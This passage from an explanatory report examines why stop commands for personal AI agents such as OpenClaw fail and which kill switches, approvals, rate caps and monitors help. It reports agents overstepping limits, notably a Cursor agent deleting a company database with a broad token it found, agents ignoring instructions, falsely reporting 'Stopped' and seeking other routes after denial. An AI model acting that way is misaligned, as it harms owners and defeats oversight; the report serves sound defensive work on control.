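Joshi lists this late Allow among the ways a stop can fail. The remedy is to withdraw the request, refuse any later answer and tell the model that nobody declined the action. Crewroom passed its tests of this remedy, which repeated a stop during an open request thirty times to catch timing errors. Sema Code's engine waits for an approval until it receives a decision or an abort signal. Old requests are probably common, because four of the five harnesses whose approval requests Joshi observed waited indefinitely for an answer.

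### Requests that have left the house

Once a mail server has accepted an email, the server is responsible for delivering it, so killing the agent, the gateway or the whole computer cannot recall it. Gmail's Undo Send works by holding a message for a few seconds before sending it. Deleting a WhatsApp message for everyone requires a new request to WhatsApp, and the recipient may already have read the original.

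The same applies to other online services. If the agent sends Gmail a single request to trash 100 emails, an abort on the home computer can stop the agent from waiting for the answer, but Google's servers may still complete the request. The harness may then record a cancelled call even though all 100 emails are in the trash. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that once their harness has authorised a request, it can't guarantee how an outside service will behave. For actions like this, a check before the request is sent is more useful than a fast stop. In one of their examples, drafting a reply to a customer and sending it are separate tools, so the harness can block the sending without interfering with the drafting.

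### The risk of killing too quickly

A stop that is too abrupt can also do damage. On Linux and macOS, a harness can end a process with SIGTERM or SIGKILL. SIGTERM is a request to quit, which gives the program a chance to finish writing a file, delete temporary data and release locks. SIGKILL makes the operating system end the program immediately, without this cleanup.

Until a fix in version 2026.3.24, OpenClaw's !stop command, which kills background shell processes and is separate from /stop, used SIGKILL straight away. According to GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-35667* (2026), the developers had already fixed this elsewhere, but !stop still called an old copy of the kill function. OSV's *CVE-2026-35667* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity and lists corrupted data and skipped security clean-up among its possible effects.

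The usual compromise is to send SIGTERM, wait, and send SIGKILL only if the program is still running. For durable services on macOS, OpenClaw waits ten seconds. Most programs quit well before that, but at the speed in the example, a loop that ignored SIGTERM could trash another 67 emails in that time. The inbox's owner would probably accept a damaged temporary file to prevent that. If the program is moving a photo library or updating a database, it is worth waiting ten seconds. A harness can't easily detect which case applies, so sending SIGTERM first is a reasonable default as long as the wait is short and SIGKILL follows.

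### Work that comes back after a restart

Restarting the gateway to force a stop may not work, because harnesses are designed to recover from restarts so that a power cut doesn't ruin a long job. After a restart, OpenClaw resumes recently interrupted sub-agents without a new message from the owner. It tries to send a notice that begins "Resumed your interrupted task". If the same sub-agent has to be resumed repeatedly within a short time, OpenClaw stops resuming it.

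To resume work safely after a restart, the software has to distinguish an accidental interruption from a deliberate stop. Joshi describes a failure in which a crash marker remains after the owner stops the work, so the next restart resumes it. This evidence is weak because Joshi labels the case "Believed", which can mean that it was inferred or seen only once. OpenClaw's recovery is for interrupted sub-agents, so one that /stop has already cancelled should stay stopped. The safer order is therefore to send /stop, wait for the result and then restart.

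An orderly restart of the gateway stops an ordinary background command, but it can also lead the agent to run the command again. When the gateway comes back, it normally sends the conversation a notice about the lost command, and this notice starts a new agent run. The agent can then look up the command and decide whether to repeat it, even if it was the loop that trashed the inbox.

### What a "stopped" reply proves

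How much a confirmation proves depends on which software produced it and what that software checked. A reply the model wrote proves very little, as the Cursor agent's "Stopped" showed. A confirmation from the harness shows that it received the stop command and acted on it, but in Joshi's trial even that confirmation was wrong about the command that was running. OpenClaw's current /stop gives better evidence because it waits for ordinary commands to shut down and reports failures. Its confirmation still doesn't cover deliberate background services, other sessions or outside servers.

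On Slack, clicking the stop button may stop a message the agent is still writing, but it doesn't end the agent's other work. Slack notifies the agent's app, which must then stop that work, clean up and confirm to the user. Both the stop and the confirmation therefore depend on how well the app's developer has written the code that handles the notice.

The best way to check whether the agent has stopped is to look at whatever it was changing. If it was deleting email, the owner can watch the mail app on their phone for a minute or two to see whether more messages disappear. The sent folder and other chats will show whether the agent is still writing to people. If /stop reported a failure, the owner should look at the remaining background tasks and cancel them again, and should leave any old approval request unanswered or press Deny. The owner should also check the list of scheduled jobs, because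 an hourly job may be waiting for its next run even if the inbox is quiet.

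## What can stop the agent when the chat cannot?

If email keeps disappearing after the owner sends /stop, the owner needs another way to stop the agent that avoids whatever blocked the command. Engineers call a stop "out-of-band" when it travels by a different path from ordinary input, but the term is of little use without knowing what that path is independent of. The model, the gateway process, the chat app and the home computer can each block a stop, and a stop that avoids one may still depend on the other three.

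The typed /stop, which OpenClaw still described as "out-of-band" in September 2026, avoids only the model.

### The Telnet interrupt

Network engineers faced this problem with Telnet, a protocol for typing commands into a distant computer. On a terminal wired directly to a computer, a user could press a key such as BREAK to regain control of a runaway program. Postel and Reynolds (1983) warned in *Telnet Protocol Specification* that, over a network, this signal could get stuck in a buffer with ordinary input that the busy computer had not yet read.

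Their solution has three steps:

1. The user's computer sends a command called Interrupt Process, followed by a marker called Data Mark. It also sets an "urgent" flag in TCP, the protocol that carries the connection.
2. The urgent notice is exempt from flow control, which holds data back when the receiver can't take any more. The Telnet program at the other end therefore learns that something urgent is coming even if unread input is blocking the connection.
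3. That program scans the waiting input, throws away the ordinary text and acts on any commands, until it reaches the Data Mark and returns to normal.

Postel and Reynolds illustrate this with a server that accepts the typed command STOP but is too busy with other commands to read it. The user's computer should send the interrupt and the urgent marker before the word STOP. An owner whose "stop" is waiting in a session's queue has the same problem, but a chat app gives them no way to mark the message as urgent.

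A later internet standard, RFC 1123, made it compulsory to discard ordinary text, according to the copy of *3.2.4 Telnet* in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia. It also required servers to support the Telnet command Interrupt Process, even if they already had a typed equivalent such as Control-C. The Telnet command "may be stronger", according to the standard, because of the urgent flag.

Telnet also has separate commands for functions that a modern stop button can fail to distinguish. Interrupt Process suspends or ends the program. Abort Output lets the program finish but hides its remaining text from the user, which is roughly what happens when a chat goes quiet while a shell command keeps running. Users can send a third command, Are You There, to get visible evidence that the system is still running.

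The interrupt did not depend on the busy program, but it used the same network connection as ordinary typing and needed a working Telnet program at the other end. A computer with no interrupt function of its own could ignore it.

### When the gateway stops reading messages

A gateway can keep running but be unable to receive a stop command. SynapseAI's *Gateway freezes after nested subagent activity, stops all Telegram polling*, a summary of an OpenClaw bug report, describes one case. After one agent had passed work to others, the gateway kept running and passed an automated health check, but it no longer processed anything from Telegram. All its Telegram bots went silent at once, and it stopped writing to its log. The remedy was a terminal command that killed and restarted the gateway. Before that restart, a /stop sent to any of those bots would have had no effect.

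In another kind of freeze, the gateway records incoming Telegram messages but never replies, and a restart may fix the problem only for a while.

Sometimes only one chat freezes. ClawKit's *Telegram 5-20MB File Deadlock* describes a fault in which the bot stops responding in a Telegram chat, with no error message, after a user uploads a 5-20 MB file there. Discord, Slack and the web chat still work. Since OpenClaw puts direct messages from every app into one session by default, the owner may be able to stop the run from a different app.

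The danger of a freeze depends on how much of the program has frozen. If the whole gateway has stalled, the agent loop has probably stalled too, though a shell command that is already running can continue. If only the Telegram adapter has stalled, the agent can keep requesting new actions while the owner's messages go unread. None of these reports mentions an agent doing damage during a freeze.

A crashed gateway looks the same from a phone. OpenClaw's *Gateway service and process* describes Macs whose agents went quiet for minutes or hours and seemed to recover as soon as the owner opened the control panel or logged in. While the Mac was in a light sleep, its Wi-Fi briefly turned off, and the resulting connection error crashed the gateway. The macOS service manager, launchd, normally restarts the gateway, but after several crashes in a row it can wait for outside activity before trying again.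 Since version 2026.5.26, such errors no longer crash the gateway.

Messages sent during an outage may take effect later. According to Nous Research, when Hermes restarts, its default is to answer the Telegram messages that arrived while it was down, in order. An owner who asked for an inbox clean-up, got no answer and did the job by hand could find the agent starting on it hours later. A setting makes Hermes discard the backlog instead.

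Hermes can also recover from some freezes without its owner. Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway* describes an optional watchdog for Linux, a timer that triggers a recovery if the program's main loop stops running. The example setting is 120 seconds. The watchdog can't detect a harmful task, since a gateway that is deleting email still passes the check.

### Why owners end up at the keyboard

A home router normally rejects outside attempts to connect to a computer on its network. Chat still works because the gateway opens its own connections out to WhatsApp and Telegram, and incoming messages return along them. The owner's phone has no such connection to the home computer. OpenClaw's recommended set-up adds a second barrier by making the gateway accept connections only from programs on the same machine.

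Both barriers are sensible for a program with access to someone's accounts and files, but an owner who wants a second route into the computer must set it up before an emergency. Without one, they may have to run to the machine, as Yue did.

OpenClaw's *Remote access (SSH, tunnels, and tailnets)* suggests Tailscale or SSH. Tailscale joins a person's devices into a private network, so a phone can reach a home computer from anywhere. SSH is a standard way to open a terminal on another computer and can also carry a connection to the gateway.

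#### The control panel

OpenClaw's Control UI is a web page served by the gateway, and the owner can open it on a phone through Tailscale. OpenClaw's *Tailscale* lists this integration as off by default. To use it, the owner has to install Tailscale on the home computer, sign in, enable secure web connections for the private network and put the phone on the same network. OpenClaw can instead publish the Control UI on the open internet, but only with a password.

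The panel lists active sessions, so an owner can find the group chat where the agent is posting nonsense and press Stop there. If a run began outside the panel, such as in WhatsApp, the button probably sends the broader of two stop requests, which also discards waiting messages. A separate list shows background tasks and sub-agents, each with its own stop control. If the panel shows that some sub-agents did not stop, the owner should retry there, according to the documentation.

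This route avoids both the model and the chat app, but it still needs a working gateway. When the gateway stops, Tailscale's route to the panel closes too. A partly frozen gateway may be more confusing. The one in SynapseAI's account still responded to health checks, so a similar one might load the page but do nothing when the owner presses Stop.

#### Remote login and the gateway service

Remote login still works when the gateway has frozen, because the operating system handles it. The owner needs SSH enabled on the home computer, an SSH app on the phone and a network route between the two. The owner can then run "openclaw gateway stop", check the process list and kill any of the agent's processes that remain, including the detached ones that OpenClaw can't detect on a Mac.

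Killing the gateway's process may not keep it stopped, because the operating system treats the kill as a crash and restarts the gateway. Quitting OpenClaw's Mac app doesn't stop the gateway either. The owner can instead run "openclaw gateway stop", which tells the service manager to stop the service.

How long the gateway then stays off depends on the operating system, according to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*. On a Mac, the ordinary stop command keeps it off until the owner starts it or the computer restarts, and adding "--disable" keeps it off even after a restart. On Linux, the command overrides the automatic restart rule, but the gateway can return at the next login or boot. The "--disable" option doesn't exist there, so an owner who wants a lasting stop has to "mask" the service, which makes Linux refuse to start it.

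The stop command requires "--force" when no one is typing in a terminal. A one-tap phone shortcut that logs in and sends a single command would probably fail without that option, so the owner should test the shortcut before an emergency.

Someone can also ask for a gateway stop from OpenClaw's own chat, but this is slower because the gateway gives current work a grace period to finish before cancelling what remains. Its reply, "Scheduled Gateway stop", confirms only that a stop is planned. A "safe" restart is worse in an emergency because an agent could empty an inbox while the gateway waits for active work to finish. OpenClaw's *Daemon* gives the default wait as up to five minutes.

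#### Power and network

Cutting the power ends every process on the computer at once, whatever state the gateway is in, though a laptop will keep running on its battery. Someone has to be at home to do it, unless the owner has already installed a smart plug that they can switch off from a phone. The cut can damage files that a program was writing, and when the power returns, the gateway may start again along with the computer. A rented server is easier to shut off remotely because hosting companies usually provide a power button on their website.

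Cutting the internet connection is gentler. Some home routers have a phone app that can block a single device. If the agent's model runs on a company's servers, the agent then can't get further instructions from it, and its commands can't reach Gmail. But a command that is already deleting files on the home computer keeps running, and so does an agent with a local model. The block also cuts off remote login and the chat, so the owner can no longer see what the agent is doing.

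#### Removing the agent's access

An owner can also leave the agent running but take away its permission to use an account. Programs usually connect to Gmail with a token, a digital pass that Google issues after the owner approves access. According to Google's developer guide *Revoke ID tokens*, users can withdraw approval in their Google Account's settings for third-party apps by selecting the app and then "Remove Access". The owner can do this in a phone's browser without contacting the home computer.

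The app may have an unfamiliar name. Yue's agent reached her mail through a separate program called gog, so an owner in her position might search the list for "OpenClaw" and not find it. If the agent also controls a browser that is signed in to Gmail, removing the app doesn't end that session, and the owner has to sign that device out separately.

Changing the account's password is a broader measure. According to *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, Google then automatically revokes the tokens of third-party apps that access mail. The owner may also have to sign in to their mail app again. The rule covers only certain products, so an agent may keep its access to other Google services.

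It is uncertain how quickly either measure would halt a deletion in progress. Access systems can treat new and existing tokens differently. Okta, an identity company, lets an administrator disable an AI agent so that it gets no new tokens, but warns that existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. Removing access at Google is meant to revoke permission already granted, so it should be faster than waiting for tokens to expire, but an owner shouldn't count on it taking effect within seconds. The owner can watch the inbox to see whether it has worked.

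The owner can also block the agent's access to the model by deleting its access key on the model provider's website. The provider will then refuse further requests, and the agent loop can't continue. A shell command that has already started will keep running, and OpenClaw may switch to a backup model if the owner has set one up with another company.

The table compares these controls.

| Control | Works if the gateway is frozen? | What it ends | What it needs | How it can fail |
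|---|---|---|---|---|
| /stop in the chat | No | One session's run and its sub-agents | Permission to give commands | The gateway never reads it |
| Stop in the control panel | Probably not | The chosen session's run and its sub-agents | Private network on phone and computer | The panel depends on the gateway |
| "Gateway stop" by remote login | Usually | All the gateway's runs | SSH and a route into the home | The gateway returns at the next boot; detached processes survive |
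| Cutting power | Yes | Every process on the computer | Someone at home or a smart plug | Damaged files; automatic restart |
| Blocking the internet | Yes | Online actions and requests to a hosted model | A router app or someone at home | Local commands continue |
| Removing account access | Yes | Use of that account through that app | A browser and the owner's sign-in | Delay; other accounts and signed-in browsers |
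| Deleting the model key | Yes | New requests to that provider | A browser and the owner's sign-in | Running commands continue; a backup model takes over |

Removing the agent's account access is probably the best choice when the damage is in one online account and the owner has only a phone and has prepared nothing. It does not stop damage to files on the computer. Remote login is the most useful option to set up in advance, because it works without the gateway and lets the owner check what is still running.

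### Add-on kill switches

DeadClaw is a free add-on for OpenClaw with the slogan "One tap. Everything stops." In *DeadClaw*, Kintupercy describes a script that kills all OpenClaw processes, stops any OpenClaw containers (isolated environments for running software), saves a copy of OpenClaw's scheduled jobs before removing them, and pauses the background service. The script sends SIGTERM first, then SIGKILL to any processes that remain. It ends work on the machine more thoroughly than /stop does.

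In an emergency, the script is less reliable than OpenClaw's own "stop" because it depends on the model to start it. The instructions for the add-on, published as *DeadClaw* on the skill-sharing site ClawHub, tell the agent to run the script when it receives a message such as "kill", "stop everything" or "emergency stop". None of these is on OpenClaw's September list of English abort phrases, so the script runs only if the model reads the message and makes the right tool call.

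DeadClaw's other triggers depend on the same software. Its red button runs the script through OpenClaw's web chat. The phone shortcut only sends the word "deadclaw" through Telegram, and the message may not reach the agent. According to ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026), an automated review, the owner has to store the Telegram bot's own token in the shortcut. If the shortcut sends the message with that token, the message comes from the bot, and Telegram doesn't deliver a bot's own messages back to it. Owners can check this by testing the shortcut before they rely on it.

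The review, which a small OpenAI model produced in March 2026, labelled the add-on "suspicious" with medium confidence. It objected that words like "kill" are easy to send by accident. It advised owners to inspect the scripts first, and suggested that those who can't should prefer a stop built into OpenClaw. This advice is reasonable because the add-on needs the power to kill processes and change scheduled jobs.

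DeadClaw also has a watchdog, and this part is independent of the model, the gateway and the chat app. It runs as a separate process on the home computer and checks every 60 seconds for four signs of trouble:

- an agent that has run for more than 30 minutes
- more than 50,000 tokens spent in under ten minutes
- a connection to an internet address the owner hasn't approved
- a file written outside the agent's permitted folder

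These are reasonable signs of a stuck or hijacked agent, but an agent deleting an inbox might show none of them. It can finish within minutes, use few tokens and connect only to Google, a connection the owner of a mail agent must approve. The limits could also kill legitimate long jobs. The script is most useful to an owner who can log in remotely and run it without going through the agent.

ZeroClaw, another personal agent program, has its own emergency stop. Its February 2026 documentation lists four levels: stop everything, cut network access, block chosen websites, or freeze chosen tools. An owner could block a bank's website, for example, or freeze the shell while the agent stays available to explain what it had done. ZeroClaw can also require a one-time code before work resumes, which makes it harder for the agent to lift the stop itself.

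ZeroClaw's emergency stop is a terminal command, and the owner has to enable it in the settings first. ZeroClaw's documented chat commands at the time only changed the model, so an owner away from home would need remote login to use the emergency stop.

Apps made for a particular agent do not rely on WhatsApp or Telegram. OpenClaw has official iPhone and Android apps that show its sessions. A stop control in such an app would still need a connection to a working gateway, so it would have the same limits as the control panel. Claude's iPhone app can connect to a programming session on a Mac. When Willison tried this, he had to approve every new action, which keeps an agent from doing much without its owner. Dedicated apps can also fail. At one point, every prompt Willison sent produced a server error.

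### Kill switches for companies

Companies can buy controls that are more independent of the agent. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells one called Agent Kill Switch. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains that a company's agents reach their models through a proxy, a server that passes requests along. When an operator quarantines an agent, the proxy identifies its requests and blocks them, so the stop doesn't depend on the agent's own software. Quarantining an agent resembles deleting a model key, except that it applies to one agent and the operator can reverse it.

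MuleSoft makes larger claims in its launch announcement, including that the switch revokes the agent's tokens and that staff can trigger it from Slack or Microsoft Teams. Triggering the switch from a chat app is safer than sending /stop to a personal agent because the agent doesn't have to receive the message. But if Slack is down, staff need another trigger, such as the product's console.

These controls require a company to register each agent, give it a verified identity and route its requests through a gateway it manages, so they don't help a typical person running an agent at home. A separate detection feature flags suspicious behaviour, but a person must review the flagged behaviour before any quarantine.

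OpenAI is moving towards automatic stops for its own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that a monitoring system alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and that they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The default is therefore to pause, whereas a personal agent usually keeps working until its owner notices a problem and gets a stop command through.

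### What makers must provide

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring a working stop control. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This is stricter than ending a run, since an agent whose shell command is still deleting files has not halted, and one that stops after moving half a database may not be in a safe state.

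The rule probably doesn't apply to most personal agents. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and certain safety equipment, but not sorting one's own email. Its duties for users don't cover purely personal activity, and it exempts much free and open-source software unless the software is high-risk or falls under certain other rules. The rule is more likely to apply to a business that uses an OpenClaw agent to screen job applicants than to someone using the same program at home.

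Public information about stop controls is also incomplete. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) records 45 kinds of information about 30 widely used agents, including whether each has an emergency stop. It is based on public documents and did not test the agents, so even a documented stop might fail in practice. For 135 of the 240 safety-related entries, there was no public information. The AI Agent Index website also notes that agents that operate a browser offer limited opportunity to intervene while they are working. The index covers products available by the end of 2025, a month before OpenClaw took its present name.

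## How much can an agent do before a stop takes effect?

Even a stop that works comes after the agent has started to do harm. How much it has done by then depends on how fast it acts and on five delays:

*actions completed = rate × (noticing + typing + delivery + waiting + ending)*

An agent can keep working through five delays before a stop takes effect. Noticing is the time between the first wrong action and the owner realising that something is wrong. Typing is the time the owner takes to write the stop command, and delivery is the time the command takes to reach the computer. Waiting is the time the command spends in the harness before anything acts on it. Ending is the time that work already in progress takes to shut down. If these delays together last longer than the remaining work, the agent finishes before it can be stopped.

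### A worked example

Suppose an agent mistakenly starts to permanently delete all 3,000 emails in an inbox, at an average of five per second. If nobody intervenes, it finishes in ten minutes. The table compares three ways of stopping it, and all the figures are invented.

A queued stop message waits until the agent's run ends. For an immediate abort, the owner types a phrase that the harness recognises. In the last column, the owner runs to the computer instead of using the chat and kills the agent's processes there, so "delivery" means getting to the computer and "typing" happens at its keyboard.

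| Delay | Queued message | Immediate abort | Run to another room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 40 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| Typing | 5 s | 5 s | 20 s |
| Delivery | 1 s | 1 s | 60 s |
| Waiting in the harness | 554 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Ending the work | 0 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 600 s | 48 s | 122 s |
| Emails deleted | 3,000 | 240 | 610 |

Waiting accounts for 92% of the queued message's delay. The owner can't make the stop take effect sooner by typing faster, because the message would only wait longer.

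With the immediate abort, most of the time passes before the owner notices the deletions. Even a stop command that took effect as soon as the owner pressed Send would come 45 seconds after the first deletion, by which time the agent would have deleted 225 emails. That would save only 15 more emails than the immediate abort, whereas noticing ten seconds sooner would save 50.

The owner would lose far fewer emails by running to another room to stop the agent than by waiting for the queued message, but only if they left immediately. If they first spent three minutes trying the chat, they would lose another 900 emails.

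The times Willison gives for Yue's four messages are a rough check on the human delays. Up to two minutes passed between her opening question and her first order, and two to four minutes between her first message and her last. The estimate of forty seconds for noticing therefore looks reasonable, but it may be too short, since nobody knows how long the agent had been deleting emails before she wrote. Nobody knows how fast it was deleting them either, so these times can't be converted into a number of emails.

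An owner who is asleep or driving may take hours to notice a problem, and the agent may give no warning. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, mostly programming agents. In 68% of the reports that covered the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Most users in the reports noticed the harm immediately, but people seldom report damage they haven't noticed.

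### Harm completed in seconds

In April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took about nine seconds (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login problem blocked it, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

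A typed stop command could not realistically have prevented this. The human delays in the worked example add up to 45 seconds, five times as long as the whole deletion took. The rate hardly matters either, because a single request did all the damage. Stopping the agent would not have cancelled that request once Railway's servers had accepted it.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that covered everything in the Railway account, although narrower tokens existed. It used the token to call a deletion command that took effect immediately and had no undo. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

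Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent's request had also destroyed the backups stored with the volume. However, Railway kept separate disaster backups off site and restored the data within 30 minutes of contact between its chief executive and Crane. Crane's company suffered a serious disruption but did not lose the data permanently.

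PocketOS was not using a personal agent directed through a chat app, and the published details come from Crane and Railway, who both had reputations to protect. But they agree that one authenticated request was enough to delete the data. A personal agent with a broad token for its owner's cloud storage could delete a family's photographs the same way.

### Slowing the agent down

Some measures slow the agent down, while others take effect before it acts or make its actions reversible. The next table compares several of them on the same inbox, with an abort 48 seconds after the first deletion or attempted deletion. The settings are invented. The last column shows each measure's drawback when the owner does want to clear the inbox.

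| Measure | Effect on the formula | Emails lost | Time for a wanted clear-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 240 | 10 minutes |
| Approval before the job | No action until the owner answers | 0 if the owner refuses | 10 minutes plus the wait for an answer |
| Cap of 10 emails per minute | Lower rate | 8 | 5 hours |
| Batches of 20, then a minute's pause | Lower average rate, often less waiting | 20 | About 2 hours 40 minutes |
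| Each deletion held for 60 seconds | Subtracts 60 seconds from the delays | 0 | 11 minutes |
| Trash in place of deletion | None, but the owner can undo it | 240, recoverable | 10 minutes |

#### Approval enforced by the harness

Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" was text that the model had to read and follow. With an enforced approval, the harness holds back the tool call until the owner answers, regardless of what the model has read or forgotten. The owner can notice a problem and type a reply before the agent acts, so a deletion they refuse never happens.

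OpenClaw has a check like this for shell commands, but by default it doesn't prompt for commands on the home computer, according to *Exec approvals*. An owner can make the harness ask about every command, or only about commands missing from an allowed list. If the harness can't reach anyone, or the owner doesn't answer in time, it refuses the command unless the owner has chosen otherwise. ZeroClaw is stricter by default, requiring approval for medium-risk operations and blocking high-risk ones.

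If an owner wants the agent to search messages and puts every use of gog, the mail program in Yue's case, on the allowed list, the agent can also trash messages. OpenClaw lets owners restrict an entry on the list to particular arguments, which could permit only the search. Pressing Allow once can also authorise all 3,000 deletions if the agent asks to run a single shell command that loops over the inbox.

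The main drawback is that work stops whenever nobody is there to answer. Joshi recommends that an unattended run immediately refuse anything that needs approval, because a request could otherwise wait forever. Owners then have to redesign their overnight jobs so that the jobs don't need approval.

#### Caps on the rate

A cap slows how fast an agent deletes emails only if it counts the emails. A limit on tool calls doesn't slow a single command that deletes the whole inbox. The cap has to be in the mail tool or the mail service, where software can count the emails affected.

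A tight limit can be disruptive. In a request on ZeroClaw's code site, a user who ran the agent for a team reported quickly hitting the default limit of 20 actions an hour during normal work. The user wanted a way to switch the limit off, and was setting it to values such as 10,000 instead, which barely restrict the agent.

Some caps apply to whole runs. An example in GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* allows each user five runs an hour and gives each job up to 60 minutes. This keeps an agent from restarting repeatedly, but one bad run could still do damage for an hour. A spending cap doesn't help much either, because a loop running on the home computer makes no paid requests to the model.

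#### Small batches

Pausing between batches lowers the agent's average rate of action and gives the owner time to look. If each batch is a separate tool call, a steered message also has a shorter wait. A pause written into one long command doesn't shorten that wait.

The mail tool should enforce the batch size, since the agent can lose an instruction to "do twenty at a time" as easily as any other. To save time, an owner could let the agent delete ten emails, check the result, and then approve the rest. This would catch an agent that misunderstood the job from the start, but not one that goes wrong halfway through.

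#### A delay before destructive calls

Holding each deletion for a minute gives the owner time to cancel it. If a stop takes 48 seconds, the owner loses nothing, as long as the abort also discards the deletions on hold. The owner who runs to another room loses 310 emails instead of 610. The hold works only if the owner knows about the pending deletions, so it needs a notice on the phone.

Railway (2026) now applies the 48-hour delay to volume deletions by software too, so that "an overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip". Abdelwahab says the general aim is to "make the destructive thing slow" and recovery fast. But a long delay also makes people wait when they delete a file for privacy or to free up space, and a message that must go out today can't be held for two days.

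#### Trash in place of deletion

Moving email to the trash instead of deleting it makes each wrong action much less harmful, though it doesn't reduce the number of wrong actions. Google offers a type of Gmail access that lets a program read, send and trash mail but not permanently delete it, so the mail service can enforce this measure itself. The drawbacks are modest. Trashed messages still take up storage, and after a mistake the owner has to separate the mail the agent trashed from the mail that belonged there. The protection fails if the agent finds a more powerful credential on the same computer, as an agent did in the PocketOS case.

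Zhong and colleagues built a similar safeguard for files, called YoloFS. It keeps an agent's changes in a separate layer and applies them to the original files only after the user accepts them. The agent can't accept them itself. They tested it on 11 tasks in which commands had hidden harmful effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate stayed at 99%, with fewer interruptions for the user.

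YoloFS runs only on Linux, and the user still has to review the changes at the end. It also can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so access to secrets needs a check beforehand.

### Rules that survive compaction

An owner is less likely to need a stop if the agent keeps the rules it was given. Joshi argues that however many times the conversation has been summarized, the next request to the model should contain the standing rules, copied from their original source. The harness can rebuild the rules from their files each time it compacts the conversation, restarts or changes model. This adds one read each time. Replaying the rules from the first message is simpler but leaves them far from the newest text.

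Yue's instruction was a remark in the chat, not a standing rule in a file. Joshi's second requirement covers such remarks by having the harness keep everything the person typed, word for word, up to a size limit. Yue's sentence would easily have fitted unless something else had filled the space, and Joshi found that one huge pasted text could do that. The requirement can also miss decisions the person makes by clicking a button, which the harness may store as tool results and then drop.

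Crewroom met both requirements in a test. The proposed test runs a deliberately bad summariser three times and compares the rules with the file after each pass. But Joshi did not repeat the test in the later check of Crewroom. A scripted stand-in for the model can also show only that the text was present, not that a real model would obey it.

The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected suggest both problems are common. In 28 of them, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's context, and in 38 the model ignored an instruction. Keeping the rules in context could help with the first group but does little for the second, so a rule against mass deletion also needs a check in the harness.

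### Do people read what they approve?

An agent that asks about every action saves its owner little work, and after enough prompts many people press Allow without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate by itself is weak evidence that people aren't reading the prompts.

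Anthropic's experiment is more worrying. The company hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an owner would, and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check. But low stakes alone can't easily explain such a large fall, because the stakes didn't change during a session.

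In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people closer to the typical owner of a personal agent. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of those seven, and about a third of them allowed the agent to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

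The usual reply is that only irreversible or bulk actions need approval. An owner is more likely to read one prompt about 3,000 emails than 3,000 separate prompts. Anthropic's data partly supports this, as users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent put to them but only 3% of single actions. However, users may reject a plan because they want to improve it, not because they have spotted a danger.

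Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts is not enough on its own. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but they let through more unwanted actions than people who were asked about each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan can't say why, and the participants had nothing real at stake. A "never" rule would have blocked those actions without further attention from them, though it can also block something the owner wants.

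*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers make these decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a denial. The study describes this as often useful, but it can feel like overreach when the user objected to the action itself and not just to the method. An owner who denies one deletion command may therefore soon see a different one.

Software can do some of the checking instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user, without anyone having to notice a problem or type a command. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, but in an earlier trial it missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. Anthropic advises against replacing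 careful human review with it when the stakes are high.

The most promising arrangement for an inbox is to let the agent archive and trash small batches of emails without asking, but require approval for permanent deletion, large batches and messages to other people. The approval request should give the number of emails, a few examples and whether the owner can get them back. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends including that last detail in every permission request.
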